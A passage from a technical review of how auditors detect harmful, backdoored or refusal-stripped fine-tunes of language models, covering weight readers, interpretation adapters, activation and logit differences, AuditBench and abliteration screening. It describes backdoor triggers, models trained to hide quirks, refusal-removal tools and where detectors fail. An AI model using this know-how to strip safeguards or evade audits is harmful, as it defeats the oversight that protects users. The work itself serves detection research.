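The readers predicted accuracy almost perfectly but could hardly identify the training data. Singular values alone predicted accuracy nearly as well as GL-net did, even though an update and its negative have the same singular values. The readers probably detected how strongly each run had trained the model, since the training settings varied at random.

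The accuracy test for W2T has the same limitation to a greater degree. All 10,000 adapters were trained on the same full set of science questions, and only settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs differed. W2T predicted their accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points and a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for models that read the raw factors. An equivalent safety test would predict harmful compliance among fine-tunes that share one harmful dataset. A simple norm may be enough for that, as it was for Paul's eight harmlessness adapters. An auditor's fine-tunes, however, come from different, unknown datasets.

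### Predicting what the training data contained

The readers predicted more about the training data from image adapters than from language adapters. Han and colleagues trained 10,177 image adapters, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity, and tested whether the readers could predict 40 attributes, such as grey hair. W2T's AUROC was 0.896, practically the same as GL-net's 0.895, while readers of raw factors scored between 0.49 and 0.61. For 20,000 language adapters, each trained on a single short text, W2T predicted the emotions in the text with an AUROC of only 0.61, and all the other readers were close to chance. One text is very little training data, so adapters trained on thousands of harmful answers might well be easier to recognise.

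The comparison with plain cosine similarity comes from a search test on a gallery of 1,296 adapters, each trained on one of four tasks. Given a new adapter, often trained on only a few examples, the method had to rank gallery adapters for the same task first. The score measures the quality of the top ten results and is 100% if all ten match the new adapter's task. A random order would score about 25%, because each task supplied about a quarter of the gallery.

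| Task of the adapter | W2T | Cosine of raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 99.1% | 39.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 50.8% | 45.2% |
| School maths | 25.0% | 33.4% |
| Programming | 88.0% | 24.4% |
| Average | 65.7% | 35.7% |

W2T was trained only on adapters for easier science questions, so it is unsurprising that it did best on adapters for harder ones. Its result for programming is more impressive, but for maths it did no better than chance. The cosine is also a weak baseline if, as its description suggests, it compares the stored factors. Han and colleagues don't report the cosine between the ΔWs, which reference-based methods use.

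### Reading a whole model without its base

Models trained to read LoRA weights can't process a full fine-tune, and complete models have further symmetries. Renumbering the neurons inside a layer reorders the weights but doesn't change the model's answers. Within an attention head, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so they have the same symmetry as LoRA's B and A matrices.

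*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) handles this by turning the model into a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. Extra nodes and edges group the parts that must be renumbered together, such as the neurons of one attention head. A graph neural network then gives the same answer however the neurons are numbered. One version puts the query–key product on the edges and so respects the full symmetry. The other keeps each weight on its own edge, so it can label individual weights.

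In the first test, the reader estimated the proportions of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia in the training data of small language models. Its estimates were off by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for an earlier graph method and 20 for a reader of the flattened weights. That accuracy could distinguish a model trained mostly on Shakespeare from one trained mostly on Wikipedia, but it would be little help in finding a 5% share of harmful data.

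The second test used 4,000 models, half of which had a LoRA fine-tune merged into some of their matrices. The reader detected fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.956. In the fine-tuned models, it correctly classified 95.2% of individual weights as changed or unchanged, compared with 90.4% for the earlier graph method.

An auditor with the correct base model can answer both questions perfectly by subtracting its weights from the fine-tuned model's, so the method is most interesting when the stated base is missing or false. The models in these tests had at most five million parameters, and Wolanowsky and colleagues expect that much larger ones will need specially designed graph methods. An auditor also can't determine what a change does just from knowing which matrices changed.

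### Training a backdoor classifier

*PEFTGuard* (2024) trains a classifier to detect backdoors in adapters made by parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family of methods that includes LoRA. The classifier learns from the parameters of adapters in PADBench, a collection built for the paper and labelled as backdoored or benign. It needs only a new adapter's weights to check it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector works similarly but first reduces each adapter to 20 statistics.

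The collection covers different base models, datasets, attacks and types of adapter. The researchers report that the classifier works on attacks, ranks and adapter types absent from its training data, and that it resists attempts to evade it. In a later comparison by Bao and colleagues, however, an altered version of the classifier transferred poorly to harmful fine-tunes without triggers. A yes-or-no classifier does not indicate when an adapter is of an unfamiliar kind, and its output includes no description that an auditor could check.

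### Making a fine-tune describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to produce such a description. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses a second LoRA adapter, which the auditor adds to the fine-tuned model before asking a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" One interpretation adapter has to work for every fine-tune of the same base. If θᵢ stands for the weights of training fine-tune i, yᵢ for the correct description, q for the question and τ for the interpretation adapter's update, training minimises

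−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q, θᵢ + τ)

Only τ changes during training. The auditor runs the fine-tuned model, so this isn't a weights-only method, but they don't need to know which prompts bring out the behaviour.

For the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tunes, each with a rank-one LoRA adapter and a different hidden topic. One fine-tune answers "Are LLMs smart?" normally, but compares language models to basketball stars if the prompt begins with a code starting with 432. They trained the interpretation adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes, and another model graded its descriptions of the remaining 100 from 1 to 5.

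| Method, with Qwen3-4B | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tune directly | 1.21 |
| Guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Interpretation adapter | 4.76 |
| Interpretation adapter, with an invisible character as the trigger | 4.66 |

Although the topics were new and the model was not given the trigger, the method performed about as well as asking 20 questions that each included the trigger. The interpretation adapter also worked on higher-rank LoRA fine-tunes. On full fine-tunes, it still performed well for Gemma3-4B but did worse for Qwen3-4B.

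In a second experiment, each model was fine-tuned on 100 invented stories about one event, and the interpretation adapter had to produce the event's headline. After training on 8,760 such fine-tunes, the adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. But the adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on the news fine-tunes, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden topics. Both scores are close to those from asking the model directly. Goel and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to small and uniform training sets and expect broader ones to help. This is plausible, but they did not test it in their experiments.

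The method also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues retrained the interpretation adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. Their explanation is that the model only has to set off the hidden behaviour to name the topic, whereas finding the trigger means working backwards through whatever detects it. With a rank-one update baᵀ, for example, the interpretation adapter may push the activations towards the pattern a, so that the update outputs b and the model names the topic. The adapter could do this without any information about which text normally produces a.

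Every fine-tune in the topic test had a hidden topic, so the scores don't show how often the adapter would falsely report one for a harmless fine-tune. An auditor would need to know that rate before using the adapter to screen thousands of models.

### More training examples by merging

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, try to get more out of a limited number of labelled fine-tunes. During training, they mix the weights of two random fine-tunes,

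θ_mixed = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The target is either a combined description, written by a language model, or both original descriptions weighted by λ. This makes sense because merged fine-tunes often keep some of the behaviour of each parent, as Ilharco and colleagues found when they added task vectors.

The most demanding test used AuditBench, the 56 models trained not to admit their quirks. The interpretation adapter was trained on 520 other fine-tunes. Without merging, it soon memorised them, and its performance on AuditBench peaked after about 300 steps. When 75% of the training examples were merged models, it kept improving, and the share of answers that identified the quirk rose by 4.7 percentage points. Boëlle and colleagues also report this as a 31% relative improvement, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%.

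Merging helped most with quirks learned from example conversations. For the hardest group, quirks learned from documents and concealed by preference training, the gain was only 0.36 points, to roughly 8.5%.

Merging also made the method less sensitive to the training recipe. On a collection of 987 language tasks, an interpretation adapter for Gemma 3 1B was trained on rank-1 fine-tunes and tested on rank-64 ones. Merging raised the average grade from 3.89 to 4.19 and made the method more robust to changes in learning rate and training length. The descriptions of the test tasks had already appeared in training, so the experiment shows that the adapter can recognise a known task in a new fine-tune but doesn't test whether it can describe an unknown one. Boëlle and colleagues acknowledge that merging can't create behaviours absent from all the original fine-tunes.

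### Giving the raw numbers to a language model

A general-purpose language model might be able to read weights without any labelled fine-tunes. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute tested this in November 2026, after a group at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks did from their weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) describe the results of the three-day project as preliminary in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*.

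In all 12 attempts, Astra correctly named the game that a small network played, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. Most of the information was in the first layer, where a person can also use a simple heat map to see where objects appear on the board. For three new games, Astra identified the layout but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole.

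In the auditing tests, Astra received two models and had to identify the bad one. It could open files of plaintext weights but could not run code.

| Bad model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 190-million-parameter model, poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Same size, poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona, against a harmless persona | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, against a harmless persona | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

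The perfect score is the least relevant to fine-tuning, because the poisoned and clean models came from separate training runs and differed everywhere. The second row is closer to an auditor's problem, but guessing would get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 right only 1% of the time, but the 32 trials repeated the same four pairs, made from two malicious and two harmless adapters. Astra relied partly on where in the model the harmless adapters were largest, which could easily be a coincidence among four adapters.

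The poisoned models wrote gibberish whenever they encountered "&lt;SUDO&gt;", but Astra never identified this trigger or described the malicious behaviour. In the model poisoned throughout training, it mistook some rare tokens with unusual weights for the trigger, but those tokens probably came from the gibberish. For the fine-tuned model, it mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop early. Astra was also told that one of the two models was bad, so the test provides no false alarm rate.

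### Many fine-tunes first, cheap audits later

Trained readers need a large collection of labelled fine-tunes. The experiments with language models used between 520 and 20,000 for a single base model, whereas TRACE ranked harmful fine-tunes fairly well with three references. Readers for image models may transfer between closely related base models, since W2T's AUROC for celebrity attributes hardly changed between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. No comparable result exists for separately pretrained language models, and Putterman and colleagues leave transfer between base models to future work.

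After training, each audit takes little work, and Boëlle and colleagues describe the approach as "train-once, audit-many". GL-net takes at most a few seconds per adapter, even for adapters sized for a 175-billion-parameter model. An interpretation adapter requires one short answer from the fine-tuned model.

Suppose making one labelled fine-tune takes ten minutes on one processor and a direct behavioural test takes twenty. Making the 4,660 fine-tunes for the hidden-topic adapter would take 777 hours, as long as testing 2,330 models directly. A hosting platform could quickly reach 2,330 fine-tunes of a popular base model, but not of most others. The calculation also assumes that the adapter replaces the direct test. If it only decides which fine-tunes to test first, the platform still has to run those tests. Judging by Goel and colleagues' results, the platform would also need new labelled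 fine-tunes for each new kind of behaviour.

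## What a few forward passes add

An auditor who can read a fine-tuned model's weights can nearly always run the model too. So a weights-only proxy is worth using only if it predicts behaviour better than a short run using similar compute, or if it adds information that the run doesn't provide.

### How short a run can be

In the simplest version, the auditor sends the fine-tuned model 30 harmful requests and reads the first 20 tokens of each answer, which is usually enough to tell a refusal from compliance. If the true compliance rate is 40%, the measured rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. That is coarse, but it easily distinguishes this model from a base model that complies 5% of the time. This test measures the behaviour directly, whereas TRACE's score was a poor guide to severity among fine-tunes with the same training objective.

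Weights-only scores don't save much time either, except on LoRA adapters, which the auditor can score without loading the base model. For a full fine-tune, the auditor has to load both models, and a singular value decomposition of every matrix in an eight-billion-parameter model takes roughly as much arithmetic as running that model on 30,000 tokens.

Another weakness of a short run is that it covers only the inputs the auditor thought of. Several recent methods try to address this by looking for small changes on texts unrelated to the behaviour.

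### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task often costs a model some of its older abilities, which researchers call forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. The best one was the KL divergence between the outputs of the base model and the fine-tune. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes y,

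KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

Suppose the base model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, while the fine-tune does each with probability 0.5. With the base model as p (the forward KL), the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. With the fine-tune as p (the reverse KL), it is 0.51. Both are zero if the two models assign the same probabilities.

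KL divergence shows an auditor how much a model changed on certain prompts, but not whether it changed for the worse. For example, if the base model refuses half the time, a fine-tune that refuses 90% of the time and one that complies 90% of the time have the same forward KL, 0.51.

A language model has too many possible answers to sum over them all, so the auditor can sample some from the base model and average ln p_base − ln p_fine-tuned over them. The auditor samples the answers only once, and each fine-tune then needs one forward pass per answer.

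Most of Shenfeld and colleagues' evidence comes from a three-layer image classifier. They trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much its accuracy on the clothing dropped. Because the network is tiny, they could collect about 500 results per training method. The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each quantity fitted the drop in accuracy.

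| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Activation change, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

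Neither the rank nor the sparsity of the update was useful. Every update had full rank, and the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning updates came from a low-precision number format that rounded small changes to zero.

Changes in activations predicted forgetting no better than the best weight measures, so running the model doesn't help by itself. The improvement came from comparing outputs, and depended on using the right formula. The weight measures in the table all measure size. The table leaves out signed comparisons with reference fine-tunes and margin gradients, which might do better.

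Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which labels would let a model solve the digit task with the smallest possible KL divergence. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had caused less than supervised training on other labels. This makes it more plausible that KL divergence itself affects forgetting and isn't just a marker of the training method.

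The fit was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71 for Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on maths, science questions and tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues say weight changes did not track forgetting consistently in any of their experiments, but they give the fits for weight changes only for the image classifier. They also measured KL on prompts from the new task, and an auditor often doesn't know what that task was.

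### Why the correlation was weaker in a second study

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on Llama and Qwen models. They estimated KL from 100 examples per task and measured forgetting on other tasks, including two sets of safety prompts. The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, and they conclude that the relationship "is still not fully understood".

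Much of the weakness comes from pooling different tasks. Across the 18 fine-tunes for which Chen and colleagues list both quantities, the correlation is again 0.52, but within each task it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. The KL divergence reached 1,255 on the puzzles and never exceeded 61 on the other two tasks, yet the puzzle fine-tunes didn't forget correspondingly more. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer, so longer answers may explain the difference in scale. An auditor would have to compare fine-tunes on the same prompts, and probably divide by answer length.

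The correlations within tasks overstate how well KL predicts forgetting, though. For each model and task, Chen and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers and supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers. Reinforcement learning always had the smallest KL and the least forgetting. Between the two supervised versions, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of six cases. On general knowledge, for example, Qwen lost 14.0 points after training on its own answers, with a KL of 3.0, but only 11.9 points after training on the larger model's answers, with a KL of 9.2.

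Like TRACE and Paul's weight classifier, KL divergence therefore separates kinds of training well but is unreliable for ranking fine-tunes of the same kind by how much they damaged the model.

### Reading activation differences

KL divergence reduces the change to one number. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) try to find out what the change is about. They run the base model and the fine-tune on the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each position, they subtract the base model's average middle-layer activation from the fine-tune's, which gives five difference vectors.

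Measuring a shift along a persona vector requires choosing the trait beforehand. Here the auditor instead interprets the difference vector directly. The auditor inserts it into the model's activations on a prompt that asks for repeated words, and records which words the model predicts. The auditor also adds it to the fine-tune's activations while the fine-tune answers 20 everyday prompts.

One test model was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. The predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web passages had no particular connection with animals. With a model trained on risky financial advice, steering produced a pitch for high-growth stocks in response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

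GPT-5 then acted as the auditor for 33 fine-tunes of seven models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six to play a word-guessing game, and one to express a love of cats. Another model graded GPT-5's description of each fine-tune's training objective from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant the description had the broad idea right.

| What GPT-5 had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
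|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Fifty questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The differences helped less with models fine-tuned on bad advice. Without asking questions, GPT-5 reliably detected the misaligned data or odd behaviour in three of the six.

Minder and colleagues also repeated the subtraction with the original pretrained model instead of the true base, which was the instruction-tuned model. GPT-5's grades did not change significantly on the ten false-fact fine-tunes they tried. This tolerance is useful when the stated base is slightly wrong, which would seriously distort most weights-only scores.

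Computing the averages takes 50,000 tokens per model, and an auditor can store the base model's averages for reuse. Beyond that, the auditor mostly has to find a steering strength that keeps the answers coherent and pay for GPT-5.

### Counting logit differences

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the logits of the two models instead. By default, it uses 1,000 passages of 30 tokens each. At each of the 30,000 positions, it subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and gives the auditor the 100 most frequent.

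This can reveal changes too small to notice in the model's answers. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in an unrelated sentence from one in ten million to one in a million, no practical number of sampled answers would show it. But the token's logit has risen by 2.3 relative to the rest, which may be enough to put it on the list. The method doesn't need access to activations, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

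A second version groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model with false beliefs about both baking and code comments, it produced one list of baking words and another of mostly coding words. A third list was mainly fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented training documents.

The hardest test was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false beliefs about how automatic graders score answers and then learned to hide them. One belief was that graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The list of tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum", and Kocher and colleagues could connect its entries to at least a third of the beliefs. GPT-5 had identified at most three of 52 such beliefs after researchers cut an adapter down to its strongest singular directions.

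The two results are measured differently. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a known list of the model's beliefs, whereas GPT-5 had to name the biases. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" still has to discover that the model thinks graders dislike nullable types in that programming language. Some tokens, such as "math", would look unremarkable to anyone who didn't already know the belief.

The choice of text still matters. Spanish or multilingual passages brought up colour words, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems brought up a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A backdoor that stays inactive on ordinary text might leave no trace in the logits or activations, so weights-only methods keep their advantage there, at least in principle.

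### CANARY

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) is designed to detect fine-tunes whose training data included a small share of harmful examples. Like most weights-only methods, it produces a single alarm score. It needs 10 to 30 unlabeled prompts from a relevant field and a sparse autoencoder, which the auditor trains once for each base model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few learned features.

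For each prompt, the auditor subtracts the base model's activation at the last token from the fine-tuned model's and passes the difference through the autoencoder. The method discards features that seem to reflect writing style, turns the rest back into a vector, and takes its squared length. The score is the average squared length over the prompts. To judge whether a score is high, the auditor needs the score of a harmless fine-tune, so the method relies on a reference more than its "zero-label" description suggests.

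Parekh mixed bad medical advice into the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B at shares from 1% to 20%. The AUROC was 1.000 at every share, compared with about 0.5 for harmless legal data and random tokens. According to the abstract, the result at 1% held across four model architectures, but the main experiments used only Qwen2.5-0.5B. At a 5% share, the AUROC for SmolLM2-1.7B was about 0.82.

The AUROC was perfect at every share, but the gap between contaminated and clean scores didn't widen as the share rose from 1% (3.28 standard deviations) to 10% (2.99). If the harmful examples caused the gap, ten times as many should have widened it, and Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share is based on that assumption. The score may therefore detect something that all the contaminated runs had in common, and it evidently can't rank them by severity.

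Parekh claims that no test of outputs could have detected contamination this low, but a few hundred prompts might well have revealed a problem. The comparison used amplified answers to only 30 prompts, and a model that gives a harmful answer 3% of the time has a 40% chance of giving none in a test that small.

For LoRA adapters of rank 4, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh says that using such adapters to evade detection is self-defeating because they also limit how much harm a model can learn. That is hard to accept, given how much misalignment Drake and Eberstadt produced with rank-1 adapters. The drop in AUROC may also partly explain why CANARY did so much worse than TRACE in Bao and colleagues' comparison.

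In a separate test, Parekh used the score to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones on a single model. CANARY and plain KL divergence between the two models' logits both had an AUROC of 0.96. Parekh doesn't report how well KL detects contaminated models, which is the comparison an auditor would most want. If KL did as well as CANARY there, an auditor would need the autoencoder only if they wanted to use its features to locate or suppress the harmful behaviour.

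### AuditBench and the investigating agent

These methods mostly produce clues that somebody has to interpret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much various tools help an AI agent do this. It used 56 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours with four training recipes for each behaviour. The behaviours include flattery, secret loyalty to a country, and opposition to AI regulation.

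The agent can always chat with the model, and the 13 configurations differ in which other tools it has. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each configuration, or 11,648 in all. An audit succeeds if any of the agent's final guesses (up to ten) describes the hidden behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50% without using the model's internals. In these tools, a second language model writes varied prompts, runs the fine-tune on all of them, and returns the results together. In one version, the fine-tune itself writes messages that a user might send.

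That version could also find a trigger. One fine-tuned model gives effusive praise only to researchers at Anthropic. When prompted to write user messages, it produced some in which the user began by introducing themselves as an Anthropic researcher. Sending these messages back to the model exposed the behaviour. The model had learned to imitate the prompts in its training data, so running it revealed an input the auditor had no reason to try. This might work less well on a model trained to predict only the answers, since that training would teach it less about what the prompts looked like.

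Tools that use the model's internals had mixed results. The best was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On one group of fine-tunes, it did better than chat for eight of the 14 behaviours, and raised the success rate for opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. But its answers were often too vague to help. None of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues describe uses the weight update, so the benchmark doesn't show how a weights-only score would compare.

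They also tested each tool without the agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The agent would use a useful tool five or ten times and then go back to ordinary chat. It also followed false leads, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as incidental.

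This gap should make auditors cautious about high AUROCs for weights-only scores, because an AUROC also measures a tool in isolation. An agent can use a score of 0.9 to decide which model to examine, but the score doesn't help it decide what to ask, whereas a list of words can.

### Are the test models too easy?

Based on their own success, Minder and colleagues argue that researchers' test models are unrealistically easy to detect because each was trained on a narrow set of examples. If every training document is about baking, training can reduce the loss by shifting the model's activations towards baking all the time, so the shift appears even at the start of an unrelated web page.

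To test this, they took three models trained on false facts and reset their activations along the difference vector to the base model's values. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three, so the shift had helped the models fit that data. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting.

Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even with only 4,000 passages added to 40,000 documents. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, while training on a broader specialist domain left a partial one.

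The criticism applies to weights-based results too. A constant shift in activations is the kind of change that a steering direction or a low-rank update describes best. Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code models, Paul's adapters and Goel and colleagues' hidden topics all came from narrow training, so the results may overstate how well the same methods would work on a general-purpose fine-tune with a few bad examples in its data.

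However, mixing in other data can also weaken the behaviour itself, and a method shouldn't be marked down for missing something the model hardly learned. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the lowest mixing ratio, but the model had also learned the false facts less well. Weaker learning explains only part of the trace's fading, because the Qwen and Gemma models retained more of the false facts while their traces faded.

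Some methods still detect the change after diluted training. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' did at every mixing ratio, even with twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, and GPT-5 made better guesses from those tokens. Among methods that use the weights, TRACE still worked on large, mostly harmless datasets, and WeightWatch worked on OLMo's broad instruction training. Weights-only scores and logit differences still need to be tested on the same diluted fine-tunes, to see whether adding the weights improves a prediction made from the logits.

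How realistic narrow test models are also depends on whom the auditor is worried about. Someone who wants an uncensored model and has no reason to hide it may well train only on a few thousand harmful answers, as researchers do. Narrow test models are less realistic when the concern is a publisher who hides harmful examples in a large ordinary dataset or accidentally damages a model's refusals.

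## Screening public checkpoints in practice

Researchers made most of the fine-tunes in the preceding experiments themselves, so they knew the base model, the data and the recipe. A hosting platform, however, receives models from strangers. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) is closer to the platform's situation because it audits public checkpoints (published sets of weights) to find out whether somebody has removed a model's ability to refuse.

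Screening a public checkpoint correctly can matter a great deal. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports a pilot test of 27 models on terrorism-related requests, in which two publicly downloadable versions without safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

### The refusal gap and the top share

The auditor needs the candidate checkpoint and a trusted copy of its base model. Hurtado combines measurements of activations and of the weight update.

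The activation measurement uses 500 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one that has a similar topic and starts with the same verb. The auditor runs the base model on all of them and extracts a refusal direction r̂ for each layer in the middle third of the network (layers 10 to 21 of 32, for example). For both models, the auditor then computes

gap = average over layers of r̂ · (mean h on harmful prompts − mean h on harmless prompts)

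ρ = gap of the candidate / gap of the base model

where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt. If the base model's gap is 12 and the candidate's is 3, ρ is 0.25. An intact model has a ρ near 1, and plain abliteration brings it close to 0. Dividing by the base model's gap makes models with different activation scales comparable.

The weight measurement, E₁, is the average top share (the share of the update's energy in its top singular value) across the attention output matrices and last MLP matrices in the same layers. Zhong and Raghunathan's WeightWatch examines the same two kinds of matrix. E₁ equals 1 for plain abliteration.

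To combine the signals, the auditor subtracts each signal's average over a reference population and divides by its standard deviation. The auditor then reverses the sign of the result for ρ, because a low ρ is suspicious, and adds the two results. The candidates in the table are invented, with an assumed average of 0.6 for both signals and assumed standard deviations of 0.4 for ρ and 0.3 for E₁.

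| Candidate | ρ | E₁ | Standardised −ρ | Standardised E₁ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain abliteration | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.58 |
| Refusal removed along several directions | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Refusals strengthened | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.50 | 1.33 | −0.17 |
| Ordinary full fine-tune | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.33 | −2.33 |

With a threshold of zero, the audit flags only the two candidates that lost their refusals. The refusal gap alone would probably miss the second candidate, and the top share alone would flag the third.

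### What each signal misses

The refusal gap covers only one direction per layer, so according to Hurtado it can miss models made with Heretic, an automatic tool that removes refusal along several directions at once and is behind more than 1,000 published checkpoints. It can also miss changes in reasoning models, which may decide whether to refuse while writing out their reasoning, after the last token of the prompt. In both cases the edits were still concentrated enough in weight space to give a high E₁.

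E₁ measures how simple an edit is, but doesn't identify what the edit does. Hurtado applied a refusal-strengthening edit to an abliterated model, which raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 12% to 100%, but E₁ was still 1.0. A merged rank-one LoRA adapter also has an E₁ of 1 in every matrix it changes, whatever its training data. When E₁ is used alone, the threshold for flagging a model is 0.5. Most matrices in one AuditBench adapter reached that level, so a harmless adapter with a similar spectrum could easily be flagged.

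In another check, Hurtado removed a direction perpendicular to r̂. The refusal gap hardly changed (ρ was 0.99), while E₁ was 1.0. The edited model gave no unsafe answers, so flagging it would have been a false alarm, although Hurtado presents this as a case in which the weights reveal an edit that the activations miss.

### The test on public models

Hurtado's registry lists 273 checkpoints of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. Processing a checkpoint required downloading its full weights, generating answers and running a safety classifier on them, and computing both signals. Hurtado fully processed 71 checkpoints on a single workstation with 64 GB of memory. The classifier labeled 57 checkpoints uncensored based on their answers to harmful prompts. Hurtado compared these with 37 benign checkpoints: 26 instruction fine-tunes, nine merges of several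 models, and two instruction-tuned models.

The AUROCs in the table cover all 94 checkpoints, except in the AMS row, which leaves out two benign checkpoints. For the other two columns, Hurtado set the threshold on three model families and applied it to the fourth.

| Method | AUROC | Uncensored models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Refusal gap alone | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
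| Top share alone | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| AMS, with a trusted baseline | 0.66 | 42% | 20% |

Combining the signals clearly helped, catching 18 percentage points more of the uncensored models than the top share alone at the same false alarm rate. The rates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 81% to 96% for detection and 3% to 22% for false alarms. One of the four families is a close relative of another, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method would work on an unfamiliar architecture.

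Hurtado's choice of benign models probably makes the false alarm rate look lower than it is. Of the 71 processed checkpoints, 14 still refused, and Hurtado left them out of the evaluation. These appear to be failed attempts to uncensor a model, a harmless kind of case that E₁ tends to flag. If the audit had flagged all 14, the false alarm rate would have been 35% instead of 11%. The benign set also contains no models with strengthened refusals. Hurtado says the false alarms were concentrated in merges, but at the threshold fitted to the whole set, the audit wrongly flagged two of nine merges and three of 26 fine-tunes, too few to show a difference.

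AMS, the weakest method in the table, is a scanner that Google released in April 2026. It measures how many standard deviations separate harmful from harmless prompts in a model's activations, and can compare the result with a trusted baseline. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) says a scan takes 10 to 40 seconds. The scan runs pairs of prompts through the model but doesn't generate answers, although *Introducing AMS* describes it as working "without sending a single prompt".

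The announcement gives separations of 3.8 to 8.4 for instruction-tuned models and 3.3 for an abliterated one. The gap of 0.5 between the abliterated model and the lowest instruction-tuned one is small compared with the 95% intervals in the accompanying paper, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), which have a median width of 3.4. AMS classified 10 of 14 models correctly when the thresholds for each model were set using the other 13. The correlation between separation and compliance with harmful requests was −0.55.

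One of the 14, an uncensored fine-tune called DarkIdol, complied with 97% of harmful requests, yet its separation was 5.45 and its refusal direction was intact. A model can evidently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones while complying with both. Hurtado's refusal gap might well miss such a model too, and the audit would then depend on E₁.

### How many flags would be right

An auditor wants to know how likely a flagged model is to be uncensored, and this depends on how common uncensored models are. If p is their share of all models, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

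share of flags that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The table applies the held-out rates of 90% and 11% to 10,000 checkpoints.

| Uncensored share | Uncensored and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Correct flags | Uncensored and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61%, as in the evaluation set | 5,490 | 429 | 93% | 610 |
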